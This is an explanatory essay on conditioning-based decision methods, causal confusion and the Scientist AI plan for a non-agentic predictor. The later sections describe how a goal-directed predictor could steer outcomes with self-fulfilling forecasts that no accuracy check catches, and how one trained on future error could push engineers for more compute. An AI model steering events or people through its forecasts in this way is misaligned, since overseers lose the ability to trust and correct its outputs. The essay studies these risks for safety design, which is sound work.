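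Bayes' rule gives the answer of a perfect predictor:

$$P(a \mid \text{success}) = \frac{P(a)\,P(\text{success} \mid a)}{P(\text{success})}$$

Here *P(a)* is the share of past actors who took action *a*. The answer therefore depends on both how popular an action was and how often it worked.

### When habit outweighs merit

Suppose that 90% of growers with a diseased orchard used spray A, which saves the orchard half the time. The other 10% used spray B, which saves it 90% of the time. Out of 100 growers, 45 saved their orchards with A and 9 with B. A predictor conditioned only on a grower's success should answer A with probability 45/54, or about 0.83. This prediction is correct for those growers, but B is the better spray to choose today.

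The result also depends on how the program uses the predictor's answer. If it takes the most likely action, it always uses A and saves 50% of orchards, fewer than the 54% the growers saved. If it picks an action at random in proportion to the predictor's probabilities, it saves about 57%.

Russo (2026) proved in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that the second method never does worse than the past actors if the predictor is exact and "success" means what the user wants. For a single decision, the relative gain is the squared ratio of the success rates' standard deviation to their mean, with each action weighted by how often the past actors chose it. For the sprays this is (0.12/0.54)² = 0.049, which matches the rise from 54% to 56.7%.

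The gain from conditioning on success can be tiny. In Russo's example, two equally popular options succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Always taking the better one would raise the success rate from 50% to 50.5%, but conditioning on success raises it only to 50.005%. Russo showed that the gain equals a standard measure of how far the new action probabilities have moved from the old ones, so an operator can notice a small gain by comparing the two sets of probabilities, without running new trials.

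Success conditioning also limits harm the way a quantilizer does. Since *P*(success | *a*) is at most 1, no action becomes more than 1/*P*(success) times as likely as it was among past actors. For the sprays, this factor is 1.85. If the user asks for something that only one in a million past attempts achieved, the factor is a million, and the limit is too loose to be useful.

Repeating the procedure wears the habit down. Developers let the new policy act, keep the successful attempts, fit the predictor to those and condition again. In the orchard example, B becomes the more likely choice in the fourth round:

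| Rounds of conditioning | Probability of spray B | Orchards saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 54% |
| 1 | 0.17 | 57% |
| 4 | 0.54 | 72% |
| 10 | 0.98 | 89% |

Brun and Sun (2026) resolved an open question by proving, in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, that for a broad class of problems this converges to the best policy that uses only actions the starting policy sometimes takes. A spray that no grower ever tried therefore keeps probability zero, however good it is. For single decisions, the number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the required precision. Their bound guarantees that 12 rounds bring the orchard program within one percentage point of the 90% that B achieves. For long sequences of decisions, the guaranteed convergence is much slower.

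But repetition brings reward training back. Russo showed that if developers collect fresh attempts after every small training step, the procedure is identical to REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. After ten rounds of acting and keeping the successes, a predictor has been selected for the results of its outputs, unlike one that answers a single question from a fixed archive.

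The program can remove the habit without new trials if it also gets *P*(*a*) and divides *P*(*a* | success) by it. The result is 0.83/0.90 = 0.93 for A and 0.17/0.10 = 1.67 for B, so B ranks first. This ratio equals *P*(success | *a*)/*P*(success), so the program is again comparing how well each action works, as in the expected-value procedure. For rare actions, both probabilities are very small, and small errors in either can change the ranking.

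### When luck looks like skill

Suppose a safe action always returns 3, while a lottery returns 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, which averages 1. If the program conditions the model on people having got 10, the model assigns probability 1 to the lottery, because nobody ever got 10 from the safe action. More data can't change this. A program that picks its action this way gets 1 on average, although the safe action would return 3 every time.

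Asking for a return of 3 would have selected the safe action, but the user has to know to ask for 3. Sometimes no request works. In an example from *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022), the only possible returns are 0 and 1. A good action might succeed 90% of the time but have been taken by only 10% of past actors, while the other 90% took a bad action that succeeds 10% of the time. Each action then accounts for 9 successes in every 100 past attempts, so conditioning on success makes the two equally likely. The program succeeds half the time, although always taking the good action would succeed 90% of the time.

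Many developers define success as any return above a threshold, which can improve or worsen the new policy. Russo illustrates this with 100 options. One reliably returns about 0.9, and the other 99 average 0.5 but often return close to 0 or 1. A moderately high threshold separates the reliable option from the rest better than the average does. If the threshold is too high, it favours the volatile options, which sometimes return close to 1, and the new policy does worse than the old one.

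One remedy is to label each attempt a success at random, with probability equal to its return divided by the highest possible return. If the highest possible return is 10, the safe action, which returns 3, counts as a success with probability 0.3. The lottery ticket counts only when it wins, which happens with probability 0.1. If both actions were equally common in the data, conditioning on success would select the safe one with probability 0.75. With these labels, Russo's guarantee of improvement applies to the average return itself.

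*Planning as inference*, also called control as inference, is a related method with the same weakness. It adds an imaginary success event to the model, with a probability that grows exponentially with the return, and conditions on that event. A whole course of events τ, including the actions and everything that chance contributes, then has the probability

$$P(\tau \mid \text{success}) \propto P(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)}$$

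where *r*(τ) is its total return. If both actions start out equally likely, the safe one gets a weight of e³, about 20, and the lottery gets 0.1 × e¹⁰ + 0.9, about 2,200. The posterior puts 99% on the lottery, because conditioning has changed the odds of the draw along with the odds of the action.

As Russo explains, practical versions hold the probabilities of the world fixed and adjust only the policy. In this example, the weights become e³ and e¹, the exponentials of the average returns, and the safe action gets 88% of the probability. But the program then has to solve an optimisation problem, usually in many steps, instead of getting its answer from a single question.

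### From upside-down reinforcement learning to Decision Transformer

In 2019 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed "upside-down" reinforcement learning, in which a network takes the desired reward as an input and outputs an action, whereas ordinary methods predict the reward an action will bring. Two years later, Chen and colleagues combined this idea with the transformer, the type of network behind large language models, and trained it on fixed archives of past attempts. They called the result Decision Transformer.

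For every step *t* of every recorded attempt, the developers add up the rewards that were still to come. *Decision Titan* (2026), which builds on the method, gives this "return-to-go" as

$$\hat{R}_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}$$

The network reads the sequence of returns-to-go, situations and actions, and learns by log loss to predict the next recorded action. To use it, someone enters a desired total reward. The network proposes an action, and the program carries it out and subtracts any reward received from the total before the network proposes the next one. Rewards are part of the data, but training does not reinforce the network for earning them.

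According to the original abstract, the model "simply outputs the optimal actions". It did score well on Atari games and simulated robots, and it was easier to train than methods that estimate the value of each situation. The Trajectory Transformer, from the same year, predicts whole sequences of situations, actions and rewards, then searches among them for one with a high return. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore classifies it as planning with a model of the world, which makes it closer to the expected-value procedure.

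### Where these methods match the best policy

Brandfonbrener and colleagues worked out when a policy conditioned on return is close to the best possible one. Suppose that a task has *H* steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. Let ε be the chance that a step turns out differently from what usually follows that action, and α the share of recorded attempts that achieved the requested return. With the right request, the policy's average return falls short of the best by at most

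$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+3\right)H^2$$

If outcomes are not random, ε is zero and the policy is optimal. If a task has ten steps, one step in 1,000 has an unexpected outcome, and 10% of attempts achieved the requested return, the shortfall could be as large as 1.3 out of a possible 10. The bound assumes unlimited data, and the user still has to know which return to request.

With limited data, these methods can fail even when chance plays no part. The same paper constructs a task in which the only requests that favour the good first move are for totals that almost no recorded attempt reached. For a task of *H* steps, the number of attempts needed grows as 10^(*H*/2), which is ten billion for 20 steps. Dynamic programming avoids this problem because it estimates the value of each step from the values of the steps that can follow, so the archive only has to contain the individual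 steps.

To test whether trained networks have the same problem, the researchers simulated a point moving across a plane towards a goal region in the middle. The training data came from a random walk that drifted towards the upper right. In one version, each step in the goal region earned a reward of 1 and each step in a ring around it earned -1, so nearly every recorded visit to the goal had a negative total reward. None of the return-conditioned methods learned to score above zero. When the reward instead rose gradually towards the goal, they did well, although the best dynamic-programming method still did better.

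Dynamic programming also did better on most of the standard benchmark tasks, most clearly in mazes, where a good route had to combine parts of different recorded attempts. Decision Transformer did best on a task in which a simulated hand manipulates a pen and the archive held only 25 human demonstrations. The performance of dynamic programming recovered when the archive held 5,000 expert attempts at the same task. Return conditioning is therefore a reasonable choice when the records are few and good and the task is predictable, but a general planner would rarely meet all three conditions.

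These benchmarks contain almost no luck, so *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) introduced three tasks where luck matters. In the gambling task, a safe action always returns 1, while one of the gambles returns 1 half the time but averages −2.5. One third of the recorded attempts that returned 1 used that gamble, so a policy that copies those attempts averages −0.17. The second task is Connect Four against an opponent that avoids the rightmost column 20% of the time. The third is a simplified version of the tile-merging puzzle 2048.

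They compared Decision Transformer with CQL, which estimates values, and with their own repair, ESPER. The scores are the best average returns that each method reached, with 1 as the maximum:

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four result for Decision Transformer is uncertain, because the paper's text gives it as at most 0.2, or 60% of games won. In the game 2048, training Decision Transformer on all five million steps of the archive instead of 5% of them did not improve its results, which is what one would expect from the lottery example.

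Paster and colleagues also proved that success conditioning can reliably reach a goal exactly when knowing that an attempt reached it reveals nothing about how chance events turned out in that attempt. Buying a lottery ticket meets this condition, but winning the lottery does not. ESPER applies this result by sorting recorded attempts into groups that differ in behaviour but not in luck. It replaces each attempt's return with its group's average, then trains a policy on these averages. In the lottery example, every ticket purchase would have a return of 1, and asking for a return of 3 would select the safe action. The sorting relies on a second network that predicts what happens next, so ESPER can fail where those predictions are poor.

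A similar problem arises in warehouses. *Multi-Agent Decision Transformers for Dynamic Dispatching in Material Handling Systems* (2024) trained Decision Transformers on records of rules for routing goods. Models trained on good, predictable rules moved more goods than the rules themselves. But when the researchers varied the requested throughput around its usual level, they found no clear relation between requested and actual throughput. A manager could use such a model to improve on an existing rule, but could not control throughput by requesting a particular level.

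### Repairs from 2025 and 2026

Even a perfect predictor of past attempts will not combine the best parts of two of them. Suppose one driver took a fast road to a depot and a slow road onward, and another took a slow road there and a fast road onward. Nobody has driven both fast roads, so no record contains the shortest total time. For this reason, *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed overall target with an estimate, updated at each step, of the best return that any recorded attempt achieved from the current situation onward. At the depot, the target would be the return from taking the fast road onward, whichever road the driver had taken to get there.

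They tested the repair on nine datasets from simulated robots learning to run or hop, where a score of 100 means expert performance. The repair raised Decision Transformer's total score across the nine datasets from 672.6 to 688. It helped a simpler network more, raising its total from 523.7 with the best of three fixed targets to 601.9. QT, a method that also learns values by dynamic programming, reached 808.2. The robots' movements are nearly predictable, so these tests provide little evidence about how the repair handles luck. In the lottery example, the best return on record is 10, so the repaired method would still choose to buy a ticket.

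Several other repairs change what the network conditions on. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes methods that replace the recorded returns with value estimates from dynamic programming, or give more weight in training to actions that a separate value network rates highly. *ALIGN* (2026) describes a version of this used in robotics, where the policy π\*₀.₆ turns differences between learned scores into a positive or negative label for each piece of recorded behaviour, and developers can then condition the policy on the "positive" label. ALIGN skips the scores and trains a model to predict the label directly.

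Labels like these can correct for luck because they compare an action with what usually happens in the same situation. But Decision Transformer was attractive because it was supposed to work without value estimates, and the fixes with the largest gains on these benchmarks reintroduce them. If a program needs good estimates of how well each action works anyway, it may as well choose actions by comparing those estimates directly.

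### Seeing and doing

The expected-value procedure starts from an action and predicts its outcome, which corrects for both habit and luck. An action's popularity no longer affects its estimated value, and the lottery gets its true average of 1. But the prediction has to be for *do(a)*, an intervention, and a predictor trained on records may instead predict the outcome when the action is merely observed.

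Suppose a hospital treats equal numbers of mild and severe cases of a disease. Doctors give a drug to 10% of the mild cases and 90% of the severe ones. The drug raises the recovery rate from 80% to 90% in mild cases and from 30% to 50% in severe cases, so it helps both groups.

| Patients | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 90% recover | 80% recover |
| Severe cases | 50% recover | 30% recover |
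| All, as the records show | 54% recover | 75% recover |
| All, if a program set the treatment | 70% recover | 55% recover |

In the hospital's records, patients who got the drug did much worse than those who didn't, because most of them were already severely ill. A predictor given only the fact that a patient received the drug should answer 54%, which has the lowest possible log loss. A program that compares this with the 75% for patients who didn't get the drug would withhold a drug that helps every kind of patient.

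The two calculations differ only in how they weight the severity *s*. Writing *r* for recovery,

$$P(r \mid a) = \sum_s P(r \mid a, s)\,P(s \mid a)$$

$$P(r \mid do(a)) = \sum_s P(r \mid a, s)\,P(s)$$

The first formula weights by severity among the patients who got treatment *a*, which gives 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 50% = 54% for the drug. The second weights by severity among all patients, which gives 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%, because a program that treats everyone does not change how ill they were beforehand. Statisticians call the second formula the back-door adjustment. They call a variable like severity, which affects both the action and the outcome, a confounder.

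If the program states the patient's severity in its question, the difference disappears. For a severe case, the predictor predicts 50% with the drug and 30% without, whether somebody observed the treatment or set it. So the simplest protection is to give the predictor everything that influenced the decisions in the records. This often isn't possible, because the doctors may have gone by how a patient looked, which nobody wrote down. Then neither formula can recover the right answer from the records alone. A randomised trial can, because in it the treatment doesn't depend on severity.

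Even with the right columns in the data, the program also needs information about which variable came first. Suppose the hospital had recorded severity a week after treatment, and the drug had made mild cases severe. Every number in the archive could be the same, but the drug would do harm, and the correct comparison would be 54% against 75%.

*Deep Autoregressive Models as Causal Inference Engines* (2024) shows that one ordinary sequence model can answer a range of such questions if someone supplies the causal diagram. The developers write each case as a sequence, with the confounder first, then the action, then the outcome. After training, a program samples confounders from the model, inserts the candidate action and averages the predicted outcomes. This is in effect the back-door adjustment, which requires the confounder to be observed.

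Nobody could draw a causal diagram of everything for Scientist AI, so Bengio and colleagues have its predictor approximate a posterior over causal models. Each model is a program that assigns every variable an equation in terms of its causes. When the records can't settle which model is right, the predictor averages the models' answers, weighted by their probabilities. If it gives probability *p* to the account in which illness came first, and the rest to the one in which the drug causes the illness, the program choosing the action should give the drug only if *p* is above about 0.58. Averaging is better than assuming one account without stating it, but the choice then depends on the causal models' prior probabilities wherever the data don't distinguish the models. Bengio and colleagues require the data to become fully informative about causal structure only as the dataset grows without limit.

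### Sequence models that treat their own actions as evidence

The drug example concerns other people's actions. A sequence model that acts repeatedly adds its own actions to the record it predicts from. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls the resulting error self-delusion.

Their smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's games learns, correctly, that the opened box always contains the prize. When the model plays without being given the prize's location, it picks a box at random, treats its choice as if the expert had made it, and predicts the prize with probability 1. The correct probability is 1/2, because the model's choice, unlike the expert's, carries no information about where the prize is.

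If θ stands for the hidden fact, such as the location of the prize, and *o* for what the model observes after acting, the wrong and right updates are

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

$$P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The second leaves out *P*(*a* | θ), the evidence the expert's choice would have provided. A model should learn from the results of its actions but not from having taken them.

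Over many steps, the error can reinforce itself. Ortega and colleagues modelled five slot machines. The best one pays 75% of the time and the others 25%. A somewhat unreliable expert picks the best one 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model plays machine 3 and loses. If it wrongly treats its own choice as the expert's, that choice makes machine 3 six times as likely to be the best, relative to any other machine (0.6/0.1 = 6). The loss makes it a third as likely, so the choice and the loss together double the odds that machine 3 is the best.

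In three simulated runs, the model that conditioned on its own actions found the best machine only once. In one run of 20 plays, it chose machine 3 on 19 of them and won five times, although machine 1 was the best. In another, it settled mainly on machine 2. When the model treated its past actions as interventions, it tried several machines in all three runs and then mostly played the best one. Three runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic of the update explains why the model gets stuck.

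Language models are exposed to the same error because their own earlier output becomes part of the text they continue. The paper opens with an imagined restaurant ordering system that says cheeseburgers are on the menu and keeps returning to them despite a customer's repeated corrections. In human text, a confident statement is evidence that its writer knew something, but there is no such writer when the model generated the statement. If developers later add generated text to the training data without marking it, the next model learns from the same false evidence.

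This problem could arise when a scaffold has a model write a plan and then asks the same model whether the plan will work. If the plan reads like an expert's work, the model may predict the success that experts usually have. I expect the error to be smaller when the question includes many facts about the situation, since Ortega and colleagues show that it disappears once the context reveals the hidden facts the expert relied on.

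Conditioning on a goal can cause the same kind of error. When a program conditions on success, the model treats success as an observed outcome and adjusts its estimates of the hidden facts to fit. But someone chose the goal, and that choice is not evidence about the world. Ortega and colleagues give this as the reason goal-conditioned planning does not work in general.

Ortega and colleagues propose to remove the delusion in training. After the model acts, an expert who knows the hidden facts shows what the right action would have been, and the model is trained with log loss to predict the expert's action. The model's own action stays in the record but never helps predict the hidden facts, so the model learns not to treat it as evidence about them. This method requires an expert during training. If only an archive of demonstrations is available, the expert's recorded actions no longer fit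 the situation once the model has acted differently, and the paper leaves that case as an open problem.

Driving is a simpler example of copying actions without the reasons for them. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes a system that learns from drivers' actions and from images that include the dashboard's brake indicator. In the recordings, a driver who is braking usually keeps braking, so the indicator predicts the next action very well. The system therefore learns to brake when the light is on, although the driver braked because of a hazard on the road.

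### Which probability should guide a choice

Philosophers disagree about which of two probabilities a rational person should use. Evidential decision theory weights outcomes by *P*(*o* | *a*), the probability of the outcome given that the person takes the action. Causal decision theory uses *P*(*o* | *do(a)*), which counts only what the action causes.

The drug example is weaker support for the causal theory than it looks, because an evidential theorist has a good reply. The 54% describes patients whose doctors chose the drug because the patients were severely ill. A program that gives the drug to everyone is not choosing for that reason, so its choice is no evidence of severity. Given all the information the program has about how it decides, the evidential probability is also 70%. The mistake was to apply a figure from the doctors' decisions to a program that decides differently.

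Evidential and causal decision theory still disagree when the choice really is evidence about something it cannot affect. In Newcomb's problem, a player can take either a closed box alone or both that box and another containing $1,000. A forecaster who is right 99% of the time has already put $1 million in the closed box if they predicted that the player would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. By the evidential calculation, the expected payoff is $990,000 for taking only the closed box and $11,000 for taking both. The causal theorist replies that the choice can't change what is in the closed box, so taking both yields $1,000 more whether or not the million is there.

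Something similar could happen with a program that has many copies. If a thousand clinics run the same code on the same kind of case, one copy's choice is strong evidence of what the others choose, even though it doesn't cause their choices. When a drug is scarce, the evidential calculation would include the fact that if one clinic orders it, the others probably will too, while the causal calculation would treat the other clinics' orders as fixed. Log loss can't determine which calculation is right, because a good predictor can answer both questions accurately. The developer chooses between them by writing either *a* or *do(a)* in the program's queries.

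## Training a predictor that has no stake in outcomes

Every method described so far for choosing actions uses the predictor's probabilities without checking them. If the predictor skewed a few of them, the code that compares them would pick a different flood measure or drug, and nobody reading the code would see why. Scientist AI is the most detailed plan for training a predictor that has no incentive to skew its probabilities. Bengio and colleagues divide the plan into three stages. Software first rewrites the training text to record who claimed what. A neural network then learns to estimate how likely the claims are to be true. Finally, ordinary code selects which of the network's answers to release.

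### Recording who said what

Suppose an archive contains a ministry's announcement that a road bridge is sound and a local engineer's report of cracks in its north pier. A language model would learn from these texts how ministries and engineers write. Scientist AI's software instead turns each text into a statement that is certainly true, such as "the ministry stated on 3 May that the bridge is sound". Bengio and colleagues call this a communication act, which records the source, venue and date. Only direct measurements, the output of executed programs, and proven statements are written as plain facts. Everything else counts as a communication act, including most claims in scientific papers.

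The rewriting is called contextualization, and it has two purposes. The first is to keep the network from acquiring the goals of the people whose text it learns from. If a story contains a robot's plea not to be switched off, the contextualized record states that the story contains the plea, and the network has to explain that fact rather than continue the plea. The second is to keep the network from treating a claim as true because it is often repeated. As Fornasiere and colleagues point out, if the internet filled up with posts saying that the Earth is flat, the network would learn more about the people who post them without necessarily becoming more confident that the Earth is flat.

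Bengio and colleagues list what the software must achieve but don't provide an algorithm. If the software labels a doctored measurement as a fact, the network will treat the measurement as certain. They expect rare errors of this kind and suggest data-quality checks and more frequent refusals to answer. Their argument also requires contextualized data throughout, so the predictor has to start from random weights instead of an existing language model, which is expensive. They do suggest fine-tuning an existing model on contextualized data as an experiment.

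### The truth of a claim as a hidden variable

Neither text settles whether the bridge is sound. In Scientist AI, this becomes a latent variable, an unknown whose probability the network infers from the records it would help to explain. Suppose 90% of such bridges are sound. The ministry would call a sound bridge sound 95% of the time and an unsound one 60% of the time. The engineer would report cracks in 5% of sound bridges and 70% of unsound ones. Then

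$$P(\text{sound}\mid\text{both texts})=\frac{0.9\times0.95\times0.05}{0.9\times0.95\times0.05+0.1\times0.6\times0.7}\approx0.50$$

If fifty newspapers copied the ministry's announcement, and would have copied it whether or not it was true, the answer would still be 0.50.

The training target extends this calculation to every statement that the predictor might have to judge. It is the Bayesian posterior *Pₙ*, which results from updating a prior *P₀* on a fixed dataset *Dₙ* of *n* records. The prior covers causal models of the world and favours those with short descriptions. Training adjusts the network *Q* to lower an objective *J* that satisfies

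$$J(P_n)=0,\qquad J(Q)>0\ \text{ for every other } Q$$

Bengio and colleagues specify *J* by this property, not by a formula. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly, so a real network will only approximate it.

Fornasiere and colleagues call the posterior honest because its answers depend on the prior and the data, not on what the answers would bring about. It can still be wrong, for example if the engineer invented the cracks. The target also includes no incentive to gather more information. If two theories explain the data equally well, they expect the system to average over both without seeking an experiment that would decide between them.

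Outside science and mathematics, the data contain few plain facts, so the network might read "the bridge is sound" as "people say the bridge is sound". To prevent this, whenever a record reports that someone claimed X, the truth of X must be among the hidden variables used to explain the record. Each claim then gives the network practice with statements of fact. Bengio and colleagues assume that these statements will keep their ordinary meaning, because one fact about the bridge can explain measurements, reports and translations that would otherwise need separate explanations. When an audience member at a 2025 talk asked Bengio which part of the programme might prove hardest, he named this one. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025), he said that he couldn't completely rule out drift in the meanings of hidden variables. Developers could look for drift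 by checking whether the answers stay the same when they paraphrase or translate a question.

### The Explainer

A second learned component, the Explainer, proposes hidden statements that could help with a question. Suppose someone asks whether the bridge will carry a 40-tonne lorry next week. The predictor can answer at once, or the Explainer can first propose the statement "the bridge is sound". The predictor then gives that statement a probability of 0.50, and gives the lorry a 0.99 chance of crossing safely if the bridge is sound and 0.60 if it isn't. The combined answer is

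$$0.50\times0.99+0.50\times0.60=0.795$$

For harder questions, the program samples several sets of hidden statements and averages the results. It can also show users the statements to explain the answer.

The Explainer may propose inventive or even misleading statements, since the predictor supplies all the probabilities. But this protection depends on the predictor being consistent. Suppose its immediate answer is 0.90, but the answer calculated through a proposed statement differs by 10 percentage points. The Explainer can then move the result by that much just by proposing the statement. Scientist AI's objective therefore penalizes disagreement between the immediate answer and the one calculated through the statement.

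*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) measured how consistent ordinary language models are without such training. Seven models received short records, such as a news source's past accuracy, and answered each part of a calculation in a separate conversation. Potash compared each direct answer with the one calculated from the parts, using log-odds, where a probability *p* becomes ln(*p*/(1−*p*)). The average gap was 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5, or less than 2 percentage points. For Claude Haiku 5.5 it was 0.37, and it reached 0.80 on problems described in words that linked several claims.

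In all seven models, larger gaps between the direct and combined answers went with larger errors, so a gap can flag an unreliable answer even when the truth is unknown. It doesn't show which answer is more accurate. When Gemini 3.8 Flash's two answers were far apart, the combined one was closer to the truth 64% of the time, but for Haiku and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the direct answers had the smaller average error. These results make a consistent predictor look attainable on small problems with few hidden possibilities, but Scientist AI would need the same consistency across everything people write about.

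### Predicting consequences without selecting for them

The predictor has to predict the effects of its own answers. If it gave a 0.50 chance that the bridge is unsound, the ministry might close the bridge. During training, developers may ask the network how likely a closure would be after that answer and correct its estimate towards the posterior. But they must not prefer a network because its answers lead to closures or prevent them.

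Consequence-invariance also covers effects that have not happened yet. Bengio said in the 2025 talk that a system trained to reduce its future prediction errors would have an incentive to influence engineers to give it more computing power, which would make it more accurate. Training must therefore exclude both anticipated and measured errors after release.

One way to arrange this is to divide the objective into two parts:

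$$J(Q)=J_{\text{past}}(Q_{\text{past}};D_n)+J_{\text{future}}\big(Q_{\text{future}};\operatorname{sg}(Q_{\text{past}})\big)$$

The first part trains the network's estimates of the past, including the state of the bridge. The second trains its predictions of consequences. The stop-gradient operator, sg, makes the software treat those estimates as fixed numbers in the second part. A prediction about the closure therefore can't change the network's estimate of whether the bridge is sound. Bengio and colleagues have not yet worked out whether this is enough to satisfy their formal definition.

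The formal definition uses relabellings of the future. A permitted relabelling σ matches every possible world with another that has the same past, and leaves the prior probability of every event unchanged. Swapping heads and tails in all future tosses of a fair coin is an example. A predictor is consequence-invariant if

$$Q(y\mid x)=Q(\sigma y\mid\sigma x)$$

for every permitted σ and every question that still belongs to the predictor's set of questions after relabelling. For training, the condition is

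$$\Pr(Q\to Q')=\Pr(\sigma Q\to\sigma Q')$$

where Pr(*Q* → *Q′*) is the probability that a training step turns network *Q* into network *Q′*. The objective must also give *Q* and σ*Q* the same score. A developer who favoured networks whose forecasts lead to heads would violate this, because the relabelled networks lead to tails and would score worse.

The Bayesian posterior satisfies the invariance condition because its data lie in the past and the relabelling preserves the prior. A predictor that answers 0.5 to everything also satisfies it, so invariance does not ensure accuracy. Bengio and colleagues impose the condition on the objective and the training process, but not on every network produced during training, because a randomly initialised network will almost certainly be biased towards some futures by accident. They also concede that outsiders would find the condition hard to test.

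### A random walk that follows its forecasts

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the condition with a marker on a number line that moves one step left or right each turn. Before each move, the predictor outputs a probability *q* that the marker will go right. The marker then goes right with probability *q*, as long as *q* is between ¼ and ¾. (The paper's printed formula gives 1 − *q*, but the forecasts come true only with *q*.) Every forecast in this range is correct, so accuracy can't determine which one the predictor should make.

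A predictor with a goal could exploit this freedom. It would bring the marker to +5 by announcing ¾ whenever the marker is left of +5 and ¼ whenever it is right of +5. The marker would drift to +5 and stay near it, but nobody checking the forecasts would find an error.

The relabelling that swaps left and right rules this out. It reverses the future random draws and the announcements together, and preserves the prior if all announcements start out equally likely. An invariant predictor must then satisfy

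$$Q(\text{right}\mid z)=1-Q(\text{right}\mid -z)$$

where *z* is the marker's position. At each position below, the entry is the announced probability of a move to the right.

| Position | Steering to +5 | Steering to 0 | No steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| +3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Satisfies the condition | no | yes | yes |

Steering to 0 satisfies the condition because 0 is its own mirror image. Invariance therefore does not protect against a target that the relabelling leaves unchanged, which is the first of two limits that Bengio and colleagues state.

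The protection is also limited by how many relabellings turn an outcome into a separate one that the predictor's language can express. On a ring where chance picks the starting point after release, every rotation is a permitted relabelling, so an invariant predictor can't steer towards any position. Real outcomes are rarely so symmetrical. A relabelling can swap "the operators keep this system running" with "the operators switch it off" only if both are equally likely. A more complicated relabelling might turn the first outcome into a mix of futures that no question describes, and the invariance condition would then not constrain the predictor's answers about that outcome. Bengio and colleagues don't analyse how often this happens, so the value of invariance remains uncertain for the outcomes that worry people most.

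### The guardrail

After training, code around the predictor checks each answer before releasing it. People first describe a harmful event *H* in words. The code then asks the predictor how likely *H* is if it releases the answer *q*, and how likely *H* is if it withholds it. In the circumstances *c*, the predicted rise in the log-odds of harm is

$$\Delta=\Big[\operatorname{logit}Q\big(H\mid c,do(\text{release }q)\big)-\operatorname{logit}Q\big(H\mid c,do(\text{withhold})\big)\Big]_+$$

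where logit stands for the log-odds and the plus sign means that a fall counts as zero. The code withholds the answer if Δ reaches a threshold α.

Suppose the threshold α is 0.5. If releasing an answer would raise the chance of harm from 0.1% to 0.2%, the change in log-odds, Δ, is 0.69 and the code withholds the answer. If it would raise the chance from 40% to 45%, Δ is only 0.20 and the code releases the answer, although the added probability of harm is fifty times as large. Log-odds are a sensible scale for rare disasters, but a designer concerned with common harms would need a lower threshold.

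Many small increases can also add up. If a hundred answers each raised the log-odds by 0.1 and the effects accumulated, the chance of harm would climb from 0.1% to about 96%, and the code would not have withheld any of them. Bengio and colleagues therefore assume separately that a guardrail using the exact posterior would keep the total rise over the deployment below a second limit, *A*_safe. Designers would have to check this assumption for each use. The rule also assumes that withholding an answer is the safe choice, which is wrong for a system that warns people of floods.

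### The safety theorem

Since the guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimates, a predictor that consistently underestimated harm would approve its own answers. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of *H* by more than *A*_safe, as judged by the exact posterior. Their Theorem 5.26 limits the chance, written νₜ, that training has produced one at any step *t*:

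$$\nu_t(\text{dangerous})\le C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}$$

Both terms come from sorting networks into narrow bands by their loss, the value of *J*. *R*_shell is the largest share of dangerous networks in any band before training, when the networks are randomly initialised. *C*_bad is the largest factor by which training raises the share of dangerous networks in any band. If *R*_shell were one in a billion and *C*_bad were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

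The proof takes one line. Within each band *B*, the dangerous share after training is at most *C*_bad times the share before training, and so at most *C*_bad × *R*_shell. Averaging over the bands gives

$$\sum_B\nu_t(B)\,\nu_t(\text{dangerous}\mid B)\le C_{\text{bad}}R_{\text{shell}}\sum_B\nu_t(B)=C_{\text{bad}}R_{\text{shell}}$$

Bengio and colleagues call the theorem algebraic if one accepts the limit on how much training increases the dangerous share. They require only that *C*_bad be finite. If *R*_shell were one in a billion and *C*_bad were a billion, the theorem would still hold, but it would only show that the chance is at most 100%. The safety case therefore depends on how small the two numbers are, and nobody has measured either.

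### How rare are dangerous predictors?

The argument for a small *R*_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. To do severe harm to 100 initially healthy users, it might have to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of them, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of the networks in a band made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all of them would be

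$$(10^{-2})^{10{,}000}=10^{-20{,}000}$$

The paper describes the 1% as illustrative and notes that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But without independence, the share of networks that misjudge all 10,000 replies could be enormously larger. Suppose a network misjudges every reply because it has a single misconception, that emotional dependence on a chatbot is good for people. If one network in 10,000 has this misconception, the share is 10⁻⁴. Neural networks are useful because they answer similar questions in similar ways, so a shared cause for many errors is more plausible than 10,000 independent errors.

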